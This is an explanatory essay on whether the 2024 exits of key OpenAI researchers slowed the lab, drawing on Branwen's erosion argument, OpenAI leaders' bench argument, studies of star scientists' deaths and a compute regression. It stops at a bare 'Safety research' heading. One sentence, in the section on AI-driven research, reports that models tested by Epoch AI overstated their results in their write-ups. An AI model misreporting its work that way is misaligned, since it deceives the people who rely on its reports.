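# Do departures of key researchers slow a frontier AI lab?

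## The 2024 departures from OpenAI and the two readings of them

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best current level. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, competes with Anthropic, Google, Meta and others for chips, electricity, capital and key researchers. Key researchers are people who led, or were main contributors to, a lab's important models or methods. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the labs all hire them from the same small pool.

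In 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and several other senior researchers, some of them to direct competitors. Some observers expected its lead over other labs to shrink. OpenAI's management expected the remaining staff to take over the work without much loss. A few analysts thought the company was better off.

### Who left in 2024

Several of the researchers who left were known for their work on one of the two stages of building a language model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a large amount of data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, including its reasoning. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

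The departures also followed a dispute over OpenAI's leadership. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Investors and employees objected, and Altman returned within five days.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had also run AI at Tesla, left in February 2024 and started an education company. He joined Anthropic in May 2026. According to *« Je rejoins Anthropic »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), his job there was to use the company's model, Claude, in its own development.

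On May 14 OpenAI (2024) announced that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leaving. Sutskever had been OpenAI's research director when it was founded in 2015 and, as Fortune (2024) noted, had played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman. He later founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike resigned immediately after Sutskever and joined Anthropic. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI from doing harm.

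John Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August. He was a co-founder who had spent almost nine years at OpenAI and had led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. Schulman said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, began a sabbatical at the same time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*.

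Three more people resigned on September 25. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had spent six and a half years at OpenAI and led its technical organisation. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, had joined in January 2017. Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, had built the post-training team from scratch with Schulman and others. In *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention*, Meyer and Goldman (2024) counted only two of the eleven co-founders, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, still working at the company full time while Brockman was away.

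Alec Radford left in December. He was the lead author of the 2018 paper on generative pre-trained transformers, the "GPT" in ChatGPT. The encyclopedia article *Alec Radford* also credits him with work on the speech recogniser Whisper and the image generator DALL-E. Gülen (2025) reported that he planned to do independent research.

By spring 2025, five of these eight people had ties to one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Murati opened it in February with Zoph on the team, and Schulman left Anthropic to join her that month, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*. McGrew and Radford joined around March, Radford as an adviser. Zoph left in January 2026 during what Kahn and Goldman (2026) described as a wave of exits in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, with several key employees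 returning to OpenAI.

### What it means to slow a lab

People who argue over whether these exits slowed OpenAI often have different things in mind.

The departures may mean that the lab progresses more slowly than it would have if the researchers had stayed. A lab can lose pace in this sense even if it improves faster every year. Its progress depends on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and on compute efficiency, the performance the lab gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers who resign don't take the lab's computers with them, so the lab stands to lose some compute efficiency and any new methods they would have found there.

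Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have progressed without the departures, and even its actual pace was a trade secret until recently. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, published the trend in OpenAI's pre-training loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with Anthropic's own curve. Loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text (lower is better), fell over time at both labs. These curves cannot settle whether the departures slowed OpenAI. Extra compute and better methods both lower loss, so a lab could make up for weaker research by spending more. Pre-training loss also does not capture post-training, where Schulman and Zoph had worked.

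Others take "slow" to mean a smaller lead over rivals, which depends on the rivals as much as on the lab. When Schulman moved to Anthropic, OpenAI's lead could have shrunk because OpenAI slowed down or because Anthropic sped up, and in the second case OpenAI's own work need not have suffered. A lab that slows down may also keep its lead if its competitors slow down too.

Any damage from a resignation can take time to appear, because models take a long time to make and those already in training embody the departing researcher's work. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, less than two weeks before the three resignations, and McGrew called it the capstone of his time there. Mark Chen, who took over research from McGrew, said in the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the company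 had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier. That puts the decision in 2023 at the latest, at least nine months before the release. Good models in the first year after an exit are therefore poor evidence that the exit did no harm, and a bad one might reflect decisions the leavers themselves made.

### The case for erosion

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the fullest case that OpenAI was in decline in *Is OpenAI OK?* (2024), an essay prompted by Sutskever's exit. Branwen begins with the OpenAI of 2020, which had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook's AI lab but had an advantage in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth a lab's limited compute. A small group there bet heavily on unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance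 to its size, data and compute. Both were just beginning to work. Branwen names Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as members of the group, and Karpathy as a sympathizer. None of the six worked at OpenAI by the end of 2024.

Branwen argued that a lab can do quite a lot without such people. Once OpenAI had shown that scaling worked, any company with enough money could follow the recipe, including OpenAI itself. OpenAI could go on building larger models and reporting better financial results for years "before finally missing The Next Big Thing due to its lack of taste". Branwen presumed that the plan for GPT-5 was fixed before the board moved against Altman, and wondered whether OpenAI had enough prototyped ideas left for a GPT-6.

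Branwen argues that a rich lab cannot rely on copying the next idea, because labs without taste recognise a good idea only after somebody else has proved it, and by then they are behind. Nearly everyone ignored the evidence for scaling until well after GPT-3. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published the first modern paper on scaling laws, but Baidu did not become the leader. Branwen answers the objection that the remaining work is mostly engineering and data by arguing that the current way of scaling is unlikely to be the best one, and that even a lab that could reach human-level AI by brute force might not get there first.

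Branwen also blamed the way OpenAI treated its staff, arguing that exit terms that put departing employees' vested equity at risk had made it unsafe to speak up. In Branwen's view, a company that drives away safety researchers is "eating [its] seed-corn". Losing them would hurt OpenAI commercially because reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that made chatbots useful, came partly out of safety research.

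When Murati resigned, Branwen thought she was competent but not critical, and that the absence of Sutskever and Brockman mattered much more.

The argument's weakness is that good news barely counts against it. Branwen expected the decay to set in well before it became visible, so better models and higher revenue fit a dying OpenAI about as well as a healthy one. The argument can be tested by its prediction that OpenAI would miss new ideas. In June 2024 Branwen asked what breakthroughs OpenAI had published in recent years, and allowed for one possible exception, a rumoured project known as Q\*. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and its competitors soon built reasoning models of their own. But o1 is limited evidence against the argument, because the work began while Sutskever and McGrew were still at OpenAI. Coinlive reported that Altman publicly thanked both of them for it, along with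 Pachocki and Chen, so o1 does not show what the remaining researchers could do by themselves.

Other critics worried less about losing ideas than about departures leading to more departures. Researchers like to work with people they admire, so a well-known researcher who leaves can draw others out. Half a dozen recruiters and investors told Business Insider in October 2024 that OpenAI's power struggles and purges had made its technical staff easier to hire away. These sources had an incentive to exaggerate; one investor who described OpenAI employees asking how to get into Anthropic was a partner at a firm that backs Anthropic. But Fortune (2024) reported the same month that Murati was trying to recruit OpenAI employees for her next venture, and that OpenAI was trying to keep staff from leaving for Sutskever's. When Murati's company, Thinking Machines, opened with about 30 researchers and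 engineers, roughly two-thirds of them had come from OpenAI, according to Reuters.

That makes about 20 people, a small share of a research organisation that Chen put at about 500 in late 2025, so the case for harm depends on who they were. Retention figures are also inconclusive. The venture firm SignalFire found that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over two years, against 80% at Anthropic and 78% at DeepMind, its two main rivals (reported in Fortune, 2025). However, the figure covers recent hires of every kind, so it is weak evidence about veterans of Radford's or Sutskever's standing.

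Former employees said OpenAI had changed in character. One told Meyer and Goldman that it was a different company without Sutskever and a very different one without Brockman. Another, a researcher, said it had "regressed to the mean". The company had grown from about 750 people in November 2023 to at least 3,500 by September 2024, many of them from ordinary technology firms, and this hiring might have changed the culture even if nobody had resigned. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, thought a valuation of $150 billion "absolutely insane" with so many top minds leaving.

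### The case for a deep bench

Altman responded to the September resignations within hours in a note to staff, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprinted in full. He wrote that Murati had spent the past year "building out a strong bench of leaders that will continue our progress", and he named those leaders. Chen became senior vice president of research and would run the research organisation with Pachocki, Josh Achiam took a new post as head of mission alignment, and Matt Knight became chief information security officer. Altman had been spending most of his time on non-technical matters and would now turn to the technical and product side. In Turin the next day, he said that the change would make OpenAI stronger, as all its transitions had, according to SFist (2024).

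OpenAI's chief executive was raising money at the time and could hardly have written anything else. The farewell notes call for the same caution. McGrew wrote that he had great confidence in Chen and Pachocki, Zoph said that post-training had "many many talented leaders", and Schulman said in August that he was sure his old teams would thrive without him. People who leave on good terms write such things, and former employees often still hold shares in the company.

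The successors' records are stronger evidence. OpenAI credits Pachocki, who had been leading research there since 2017, with spearheading the development of GPT-4, its best-known model at the time, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Chen joined in 2018, when, as he recalls, OpenAI had closer to 20 people than 50. Pachocki was therefore already a key researcher, both men had helped build OpenAI, and the departures did not take away all of its experience. Enough important researchers remained for The Information, a technology news site, to publish two surveys of them within about six weeks in 2024, based on conversations with staff, former staff and competitors.

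The handover was less orderly than Altman made it sound. He admitted that Chen's long-planned promotion had come sooner than expected. Fortune reported that in October a shake-up in the research division led several researchers to ask for transfers to other teams.

Chen made the general argument in December 2025, after Meta had spent months trying to hire his staff. "The game is not to retain every single person in the org," he told Core Memory. The aim was to trust the pipeline that develops talent, and to identify and keep the key people. He said Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and all of them had declined. According to Chen, OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, and people stayed for a fraction of the money because they believed in the research. He said even those who left for Meta did not claim that it would be first to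 AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

Several things Chen said in the same interview explain why a pipeline might work. He thinks AI research is a shallow field, in which a newcomer can reach the frontier after three to six months on a well-chosen project, such as reproducing a known result. He also refuses to rank researchers above engineers, since much of building a large model consists of small gains in speed and numerical accuracy that many people contribute. To choose what to pursue, he and Pachocki go through about 300 projects every month or two, try to understand each one, and rank them for compute. He said more compute goes to exploration than to training the finished models.

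This is a direct reply to Branwen, because it describes research taste as something that two people exercise through a regular procedure, and both of them stayed. It does not show that their taste is as good as Sutskever's or Radford's, and a procedure for ranking projects can only choose among ideas that someone has proposed. Chen also said that he and Pachocki had spent the previous half year strengthening OpenAI's pre-training and assembling a "superstar team" for it. Someone who thinks OpenAI has a deep bench can take that as evidence that it can rebuild a skill when it needs to, while Branwen might ask why pre-training, the field of Radford's most famous work, had needed strengthening.

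### The view that the exits helped

Neil Shah, a partner at the market analysts Counterpoint Research, was more positive about the departures when Murati launched her start-up. He said in Computerworld's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI startup, recruits top talent from rivals* that the exodus "may have been a blessing in disguise", because those who did not share Altman's and the investors' vision had gone, freeing the company from internal politics and power struggles that could slow it down. In September 2024, Meyer and Goldman had said only that investors would probably prefer a leadership without anyone linked to the move against Altman.

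This explanation has some merit. Leaders who disagree about a lab's purpose will find it hard to settle which projects get compute, and the events of November 2023 nearly broke OpenAI up. But the explanation fits only some of the departures. Meyer and Goldman connect two of the eight people who left, Sutskever and Murati, with Altman's removal, and Murati denied having complained about him to the board. No such conflict explains how OpenAI would benefit from losing Radford, whom Altman likened to Einstein. Shah also gave no estimate of the time lost to conflict, so his remark is a plausible guess about only the benefits of the departures.

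People offered the same reading in August 2026, when another group of executives left OpenAI, including a former chief operating officer and the heads of safety and ethics. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said people saw the exits as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership. Companies and their friends can say this about almost any departure, and the claim is rarely possible to check.

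### Where the views part

The erosion case and the bench case partly overlap. Chen concedes that OpenAI must keep a few people, and Branwen concedes that a chief technology officer may not be one of them. They disagree about whether the indispensable people were among those who left in 2024, and whether others can learn what they knew. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning it isn't written down, such as a sense of when a failed experiment deserves another try. If colleagues pick it up by working alongside the expert, a lab that has had Sutskever for almost nine years may already have most of what he could teach. If it is closer to a rare gift, no pipeline of new researchers will supply it on schedule. Researchers have tracked what happens to a field or a team in other sciences when a star disappears. Their findings bear on this disagreement, as do estimates of how much of AI's progress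 comes from compute alone.

The two sides also interpret the labs' history differently. In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced the exit of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, who founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Branwen first suspected then that OpenAI was declining. Yet by Branwen's estimate GPT-4 finished training about twenty months later, around August 2022, and it put OpenAI well ahead of everyone else. This is the obvious precedent for the bench view. It also best illustrates why a lab's pace and its lead should be treated separately, since the people who left in 2020 did not visibly slow OpenAI's next model but did create one of its strongest competitors.

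Meta and others have offered key researchers enormous pay, and some companies have made acqui-hires, deals whose main purpose is to obtain another firm's staff, often with a licence to its technology. If researchers take their performance with them, the labs that hired them should have improved. Disappointing results at those labs would count against the erosion case, but only to a limited degree, because a researcher may be much more productive among familiar colleagues, code and computers than anywhere else. In that case, the old lab loses more than the new one gains.

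## How replaceable researchers are: studies of star scientists and of compute

The effect of a researcher's departure is hard to measure because the reasons people resign, such as a stalled project or a quarrel with management, may slow the work whether or not anyone leaves. Economists who study other sciences have avoided this problem by looking at sudden deaths and political dismissals, which have little to do with how the research was going. They compare the people left behind with similar researchers who didn't lose a colleague.

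### What close collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. They found 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties and matched nearly all of them with coauthors of living stars whose careers had been similar until then. They measured output by counting each person's papers, giving more weight to those in often-cited journals. After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8 to 9%. It still fell by about 5% when papers written with the star were excluded, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. The drop took three to four years to become statistically significant, and output did not recover.

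The economists concluded that the stars had been a source of ideas. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost more output, while ties to the panels that award grants made no clear difference. This counts against the theory that stars mainly help coauthors through their connections. The average star had 47 coauthors. With each losing 8%, their combined loss was about the output of four coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

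Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors. From US tax and patent records, they identified 4,714 who had died by the age of 60 and 14,150 surviving co-inventors. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than expected from the comparison group, and their earnings were 4% lower. Most of the decline in patenting was in joint work, as the survivors' patent count fell by about 9% overall but only about 3% excluding patents shared with the deceased.

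They attribute the loss to the disappearance of team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. This capital seems to build up over time, since the loss was roughly twice as large when the pair's first joint patent was four years older. Survivors who had many similar inventors around them found new partners sooner, but their losses were just as large. So a quick promotion or a good hire may not make up for a resignation at a lab.

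Both studies rely on deaths. *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation* covers inventors who are alive and free to move, so it is closer to the AI case. Their patents got worse after their employer's bankruptcy, and more so if the bankruptcy broke up their team. But bankrupt companies don't choose at random which teams to break up, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths.

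### Colleagues, departments and outsiders

Jaravel and colleagues also tracked 13,828 inventors who had worked at the same firm as a deceased inventor but had never shared a patent with them. Unlike the co-inventors, these coworkers lost nothing. Their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion and gave them access to more of the firm's resources. This is good evidence for the bench view, but most of the inventors who died were not stars. When the deceased was among the most cited 2%, the co-inventors' loss was much larger.

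The economist Fabian Waldinger found the same contrast in German universities, from which the Nazi government expelled Jewish scientists. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), which covers all scientists at these universities from 1925 to 1938, he reports that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local colleagues. But according to Jaravel and colleagues, he also found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

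A later study of the same dismissals, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016), found that they lowered departments' scientific output in the long run. Losing 10% of the scientists lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and losing stars did far more damage. Losing 10% of the buildings to wartime bombing lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. These results are compatible with the 2012 study, which measured only the scientists who stayed. Even if those scientists work as well as before, the department still loses the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written there. The same could happen at OpenAI, where Chen and Pachocki might do their own jobs perfectly and the company might still miss the ideas Sutskever would have had there.

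Fields recover from the loss of a star better than departments do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 life scientists who died while active and 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from comparable subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years they had offset the decline. Most of these scientists were new to the subfield, and the increase was greatest among the most highly cited papers. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel and three had edited a journal, so the economists doubt that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or publication. They think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure.

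AI research as a whole might therefore lose little when a dominant researcher steps aside. The researcher's own lab could still be worse off, because the outsiders who fill the gap may work for a competitor. In principle, a lab could also benefit if its junior staff start to pursue ideas that the old chief scientist would have discouraged. This would give some support to the view that OpenAI's exits helped it, but the study did not examine individual organisations.

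### What carries over to an AI lab

In one respect, studies of scientists' deaths understate how much a departure can reduce a lab's lead. Unlike a scientist who dies, one who leaves can join a rival or recruit former colleagues. Schulman went to Anthropic, and Murati's start-up drew about 20 people from OpenAI.

Other differences suggest that an AI lab would lose less than these studies imply. Researchers who resign can hand over their work, and the lab keeps the code, the data, the records of past experiments and hundreds of people who use them every day. The life scientists' coauthors lacked these shared resources. They often ran their own laboratories, and on average more than nine years had passed since their last paper with the star. It is hard to say whether close daily work makes an AI team more resilient or more vulnerable, because the inventors who had worked together most intensively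 lost the most.

Frontier labs also depend far more on equipment. They spend billions on chips, which makes them more like a particle accelerator than a medical school laboratory of the 1980s. In both of their studies, Azoulay and colleagues were wary of extending their findings to sciences that need a lot of capital. The London School of Economics (LSE) added a similar caution to its summary of Waldinger's bombing study, with particle accelerators as the example.

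Counts of papers and patents are also a poor measure of research taste, which is the basis of Branwen's argument for erosion. One good choice of direction can be worth more than the routine work of everyone else. The combined loss in output among a star's coauthors, equal to about four people's work, would be less than 1% of the output of a research organisation of 500. By that measure the departures of 2024 would hardly matter, but it treats a lab's progress as the sum of what its staff produce.

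### How much compute explains

If money and chips account for most of the difference between a good model and a bad one, there is less left for individuals to explain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and estimated this equation:

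ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which do not flatten out as scores approach 100%. The training compute c is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures whatever lets one company consistently get better scores than others from the same compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual contains everything else about a model.

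Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Other effects can be expressed as the increase in compute that would have raised the score equally. By this measure, improvements over the period in methods shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

The economists then compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire rise, and shared progress added 0.7. The difference between OpenAI's secret sauce and Meta's added 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

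Across the whole sample, developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia were about 60 times as efficient. Such advantages mattered mainly for small, cheap models. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are positive but not statistically significant. OpenAI's estimated advantage is roughly tenfold, but the 95% margin of error runs from one-fifth as efficient as a small developer to about 500 times as efficient, so the regression provides almost no evidence about how good OpenAI's researchers were.

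Models from the same company also differed in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Among the ten main developers, with company and period controlled for, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons.

### What this says about people

Believers in the deep bench can't use the study's 88% as proof that researchers hardly matter at the frontier. The study gives each developer a single fixed effect for the whole period, so it treats OpenAI before and after the resignations as the same company. If OpenAI became less efficient in late 2024, the loss would show up in the residuals, mixed with everything else that makes one model differ from another. The data also end six months after Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned, when models they had helped plan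 were still coming out.

The 41-fold spread could mean that skilled people and good decisions make an enormous difference within one company. It could also arise because companies release some models for narrow purposes, and those models score badly on a general test. The study has no information on who built which model.

Compute also depends on people. They have to keep a training run stable across many thousands of chips, and investors pay for the chips partly because they trust the researchers. If a famous scientist helps a lab raise ten billion dollars, the resulting improvement appears in the equation as an effect of compute. The equation also leaves out the compute used for experiments, where research taste should save the most. According to Chen, OpenAI uses more compute on experiments than on training its finished models.

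Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of their main results because they had no figures for the compute that such models use while answering. The main results therefore omit the best recent example of a new method. They report that including these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. Their comparison also starts with Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. It therefore begins well below the true frontier and probably exaggerates how much compute grew there. The compute figures for the large proprietary models are an outside website's estimates. Without those models, DeepSeek V3 was the best model in the final period, and compute was still the largest contributor.

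A lab with much less compute than its rivals is unlikely to stay at the frontier, however good its staff is. Among labs with similar amounts of compute, staff could still determine which ones are ahead.

### From lost efficiency to lost time

A simple calculation shows how a loss of talent and a growing supply of chips trade off. Suppose a lab's training compute grows g-fold every year, and departures make its research less efficient, so that it needs k times as much compute for the same result. It will have that much after a delay of d years, where g to the power d equals k. Hence

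d = log k / log g

If a lab's compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5) and it loses half its efficiency (k = 2), the delay is 0.43 years, or about five months. With a 10% loss (k = 1.1), the delay would be three weeks. Nobody has measured k for any of OpenAI's departures, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for OpenAI.

The formula explains why a rich lab can lose good people without visible harm while its compute is growing fast. If compute only doubles each year, the same halving of efficiency sets the lab back a year instead of five months. Mertens and colleagues are unsure whether compute can keep growing at its past rate. If growth slows, labs will find it harder to replace researchers with money.

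The example also assumes that the loss happens once. Branwen worries that a lab without its best people will keep finding improvements at a slower rate. If it fell behind by a further factor of 1.2 every year, the delay would grow by about six weeks a year, which is easy to miss at first but adds up to about seven months after five years. The formula also works only if more compute can substitute for the missing idea. A lab that had never thought of training models to reason might have had to spend an absurd amount on pre-training to match one that had.

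### Whether the next gains need new ideas

Two of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 disagree about how much such ideas still matter. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. If so, labs should worry about losing the few people who might find the next method. McGrew has argued that the fundamental ideas already exist, which would mean that most of the remaining work is refinement and scaling that a large and well-organised staff can do.

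Sutskever has a stake in this, since his company has far less compute than the biggest labs and needs ideas to count for more. But McGrew's view doesn't imply that individuals are dispensable, because known ideas can still be hard to carry out and much of the know-how is tacit. The history of reasoning models partly supports both views. A new method changed the course of the field as late as 2024, and competitors then reproduced it quickly. A lab that misses an idea may therefore fall months behind but stay at the frontier, provided it recognises the idea when somebody else demonstrates it.

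### Research done by AI

Labs might also depend less on individuals as AI does more of the research. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress up to October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

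The research group Epoch AI tested the harder part of the job, invention, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

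This evidence suggests that AI makes a lab less dependent on the people who write and test code than on those who decide what to try. A lab might replace a departing engineer more easily, while a researcher with unusually good judgement becomes more valuable because AI provides more cheap labour to carry out each good idea. In 2026 this still favoured the labs that had kept such researchers, but it could change within a few model generations.

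## What happened at OpenAI and Google after researchers left

OpenAI and Google have both lost groups of key researchers more than once. The earliest departures were long enough ago that some of their effects are now visible.

### OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, had 31 authors, including six of Anthropic's founders. They were Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two listed, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Two other authors, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan, joined Anthropic in its first year. Anthropic also gained five of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Branwen counts scaling laws among the ideas on which OpenAI had built its advantage.

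OpenAI kept releasing important models after the researchers left. DALL-E, an image generator, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, came out in January 2021, too soon after the departures to show much about their effect. Codex, which writes computer code, followed in August. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, then DALL-E 2, Whisper and, in November, ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

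Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers on the day GPT-4 came out, and Claude was clearly weaker. In March 2024, more than three years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, an Anthropic model first passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes. By November 2026 Anthropic was ahead on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index, and Artificial Analysis had already announced that OpenAI's model was second.

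Anthropic's founders deserve only part of the credit for its success, since the company also raised billions of dollars and hired many other people. But OpenAI would probably have had one fewer strong competitor if the founders had stayed.

OpenAI's progress after the 2021 departures is weaker evidence than it seems that a lab's remaining researchers can make up for the loss. Sutskever, Radford, Schulman, Murati and McGrew helped take OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and all of them left in 2024. Pachocki and Chen stayed, but much of the group that sustained OpenAI's progress after 2021 was gone by 2025. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, took three years to catch up, so results up to the end of 2026 are still early evidence about the effect of the 2024 departures.

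### Reasoning models and the trouble with pre-training

OpenAI stayed strong in reasoning after the 2024 departures. It released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025. That July, one of its experimental models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did a model from Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's pre-training went less well. It released GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service in July. That November, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before it announced Sutskever's exit.

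Most of the exits probably came too late to have caused the trouble, although the dates seem to fit the erosion case. GPT-4.5 came out five months after Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned and two months after Radford left, so much of the work on a model of that size must have happened while they were still there. Sutskever left nine months before the release, so his departure is more likely to have had an effect, but OpenAI had probably settled the main plans by the time he left.

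OpenAI later worked to strengthen its pre-training, which Chen called "building that muscle", and this suggests that it had let the skill weaken. In the Core Memory interview, a few days after Google released Gemini 3, he said that OpenAI now had models in-house that matched Gemini 3's performance and that it could easily compete with Google on pre-training. He also recalled that the bet on reasoning had been unpopular because pre-training and post-training were both working so well at the time.

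A rival explanation does not depend on anyone's departure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the pattern to a change in which kind of training improved performance most for the compute used. Until about September 2024, most labs used around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods then let labs reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get equal results by spending $20 million and $2 million.

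OpenAI therefore had good reason to focus on post-training a smaller model, which became GPT-5 in August 2025. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time to prepare, with Anthropic ahead of it in coding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run was smaller.

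Other labs did the same, which supports Epoch AI's explanation. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. Anthropic had been gaining researchers, so a loss of talent can't explain its choice. But a better return on post-training does not explain why OpenAI had to rebuild its pre-training afterwards. When Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on the model, credited a large improvement in pre-training as well as post-training, so OpenAI had missed gains that were still available.

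Both explanations may be partly right. A lab that moves its people and compute to a more profitable method will lose some skill at the old one, and Radford's absence would make that skill harder to recover. But Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a July 2026 analysis for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model.

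OpenAI decided to pursue the reasoning work that produced o1 before any of the eight researchers left, and it had probably planned GPT-4.5 by then too. GPT-5 is mixed evidence about Chen and Pachocki's own leadership, and the models of 2026 are better evidence. With those models, OpenAI remained one of the top labs but did not regain the clear lead it had in 2023. Claude 3 Opus had ended that lead in March 2024, two months before Sutskever resigned.

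### Safety research at OpenAI

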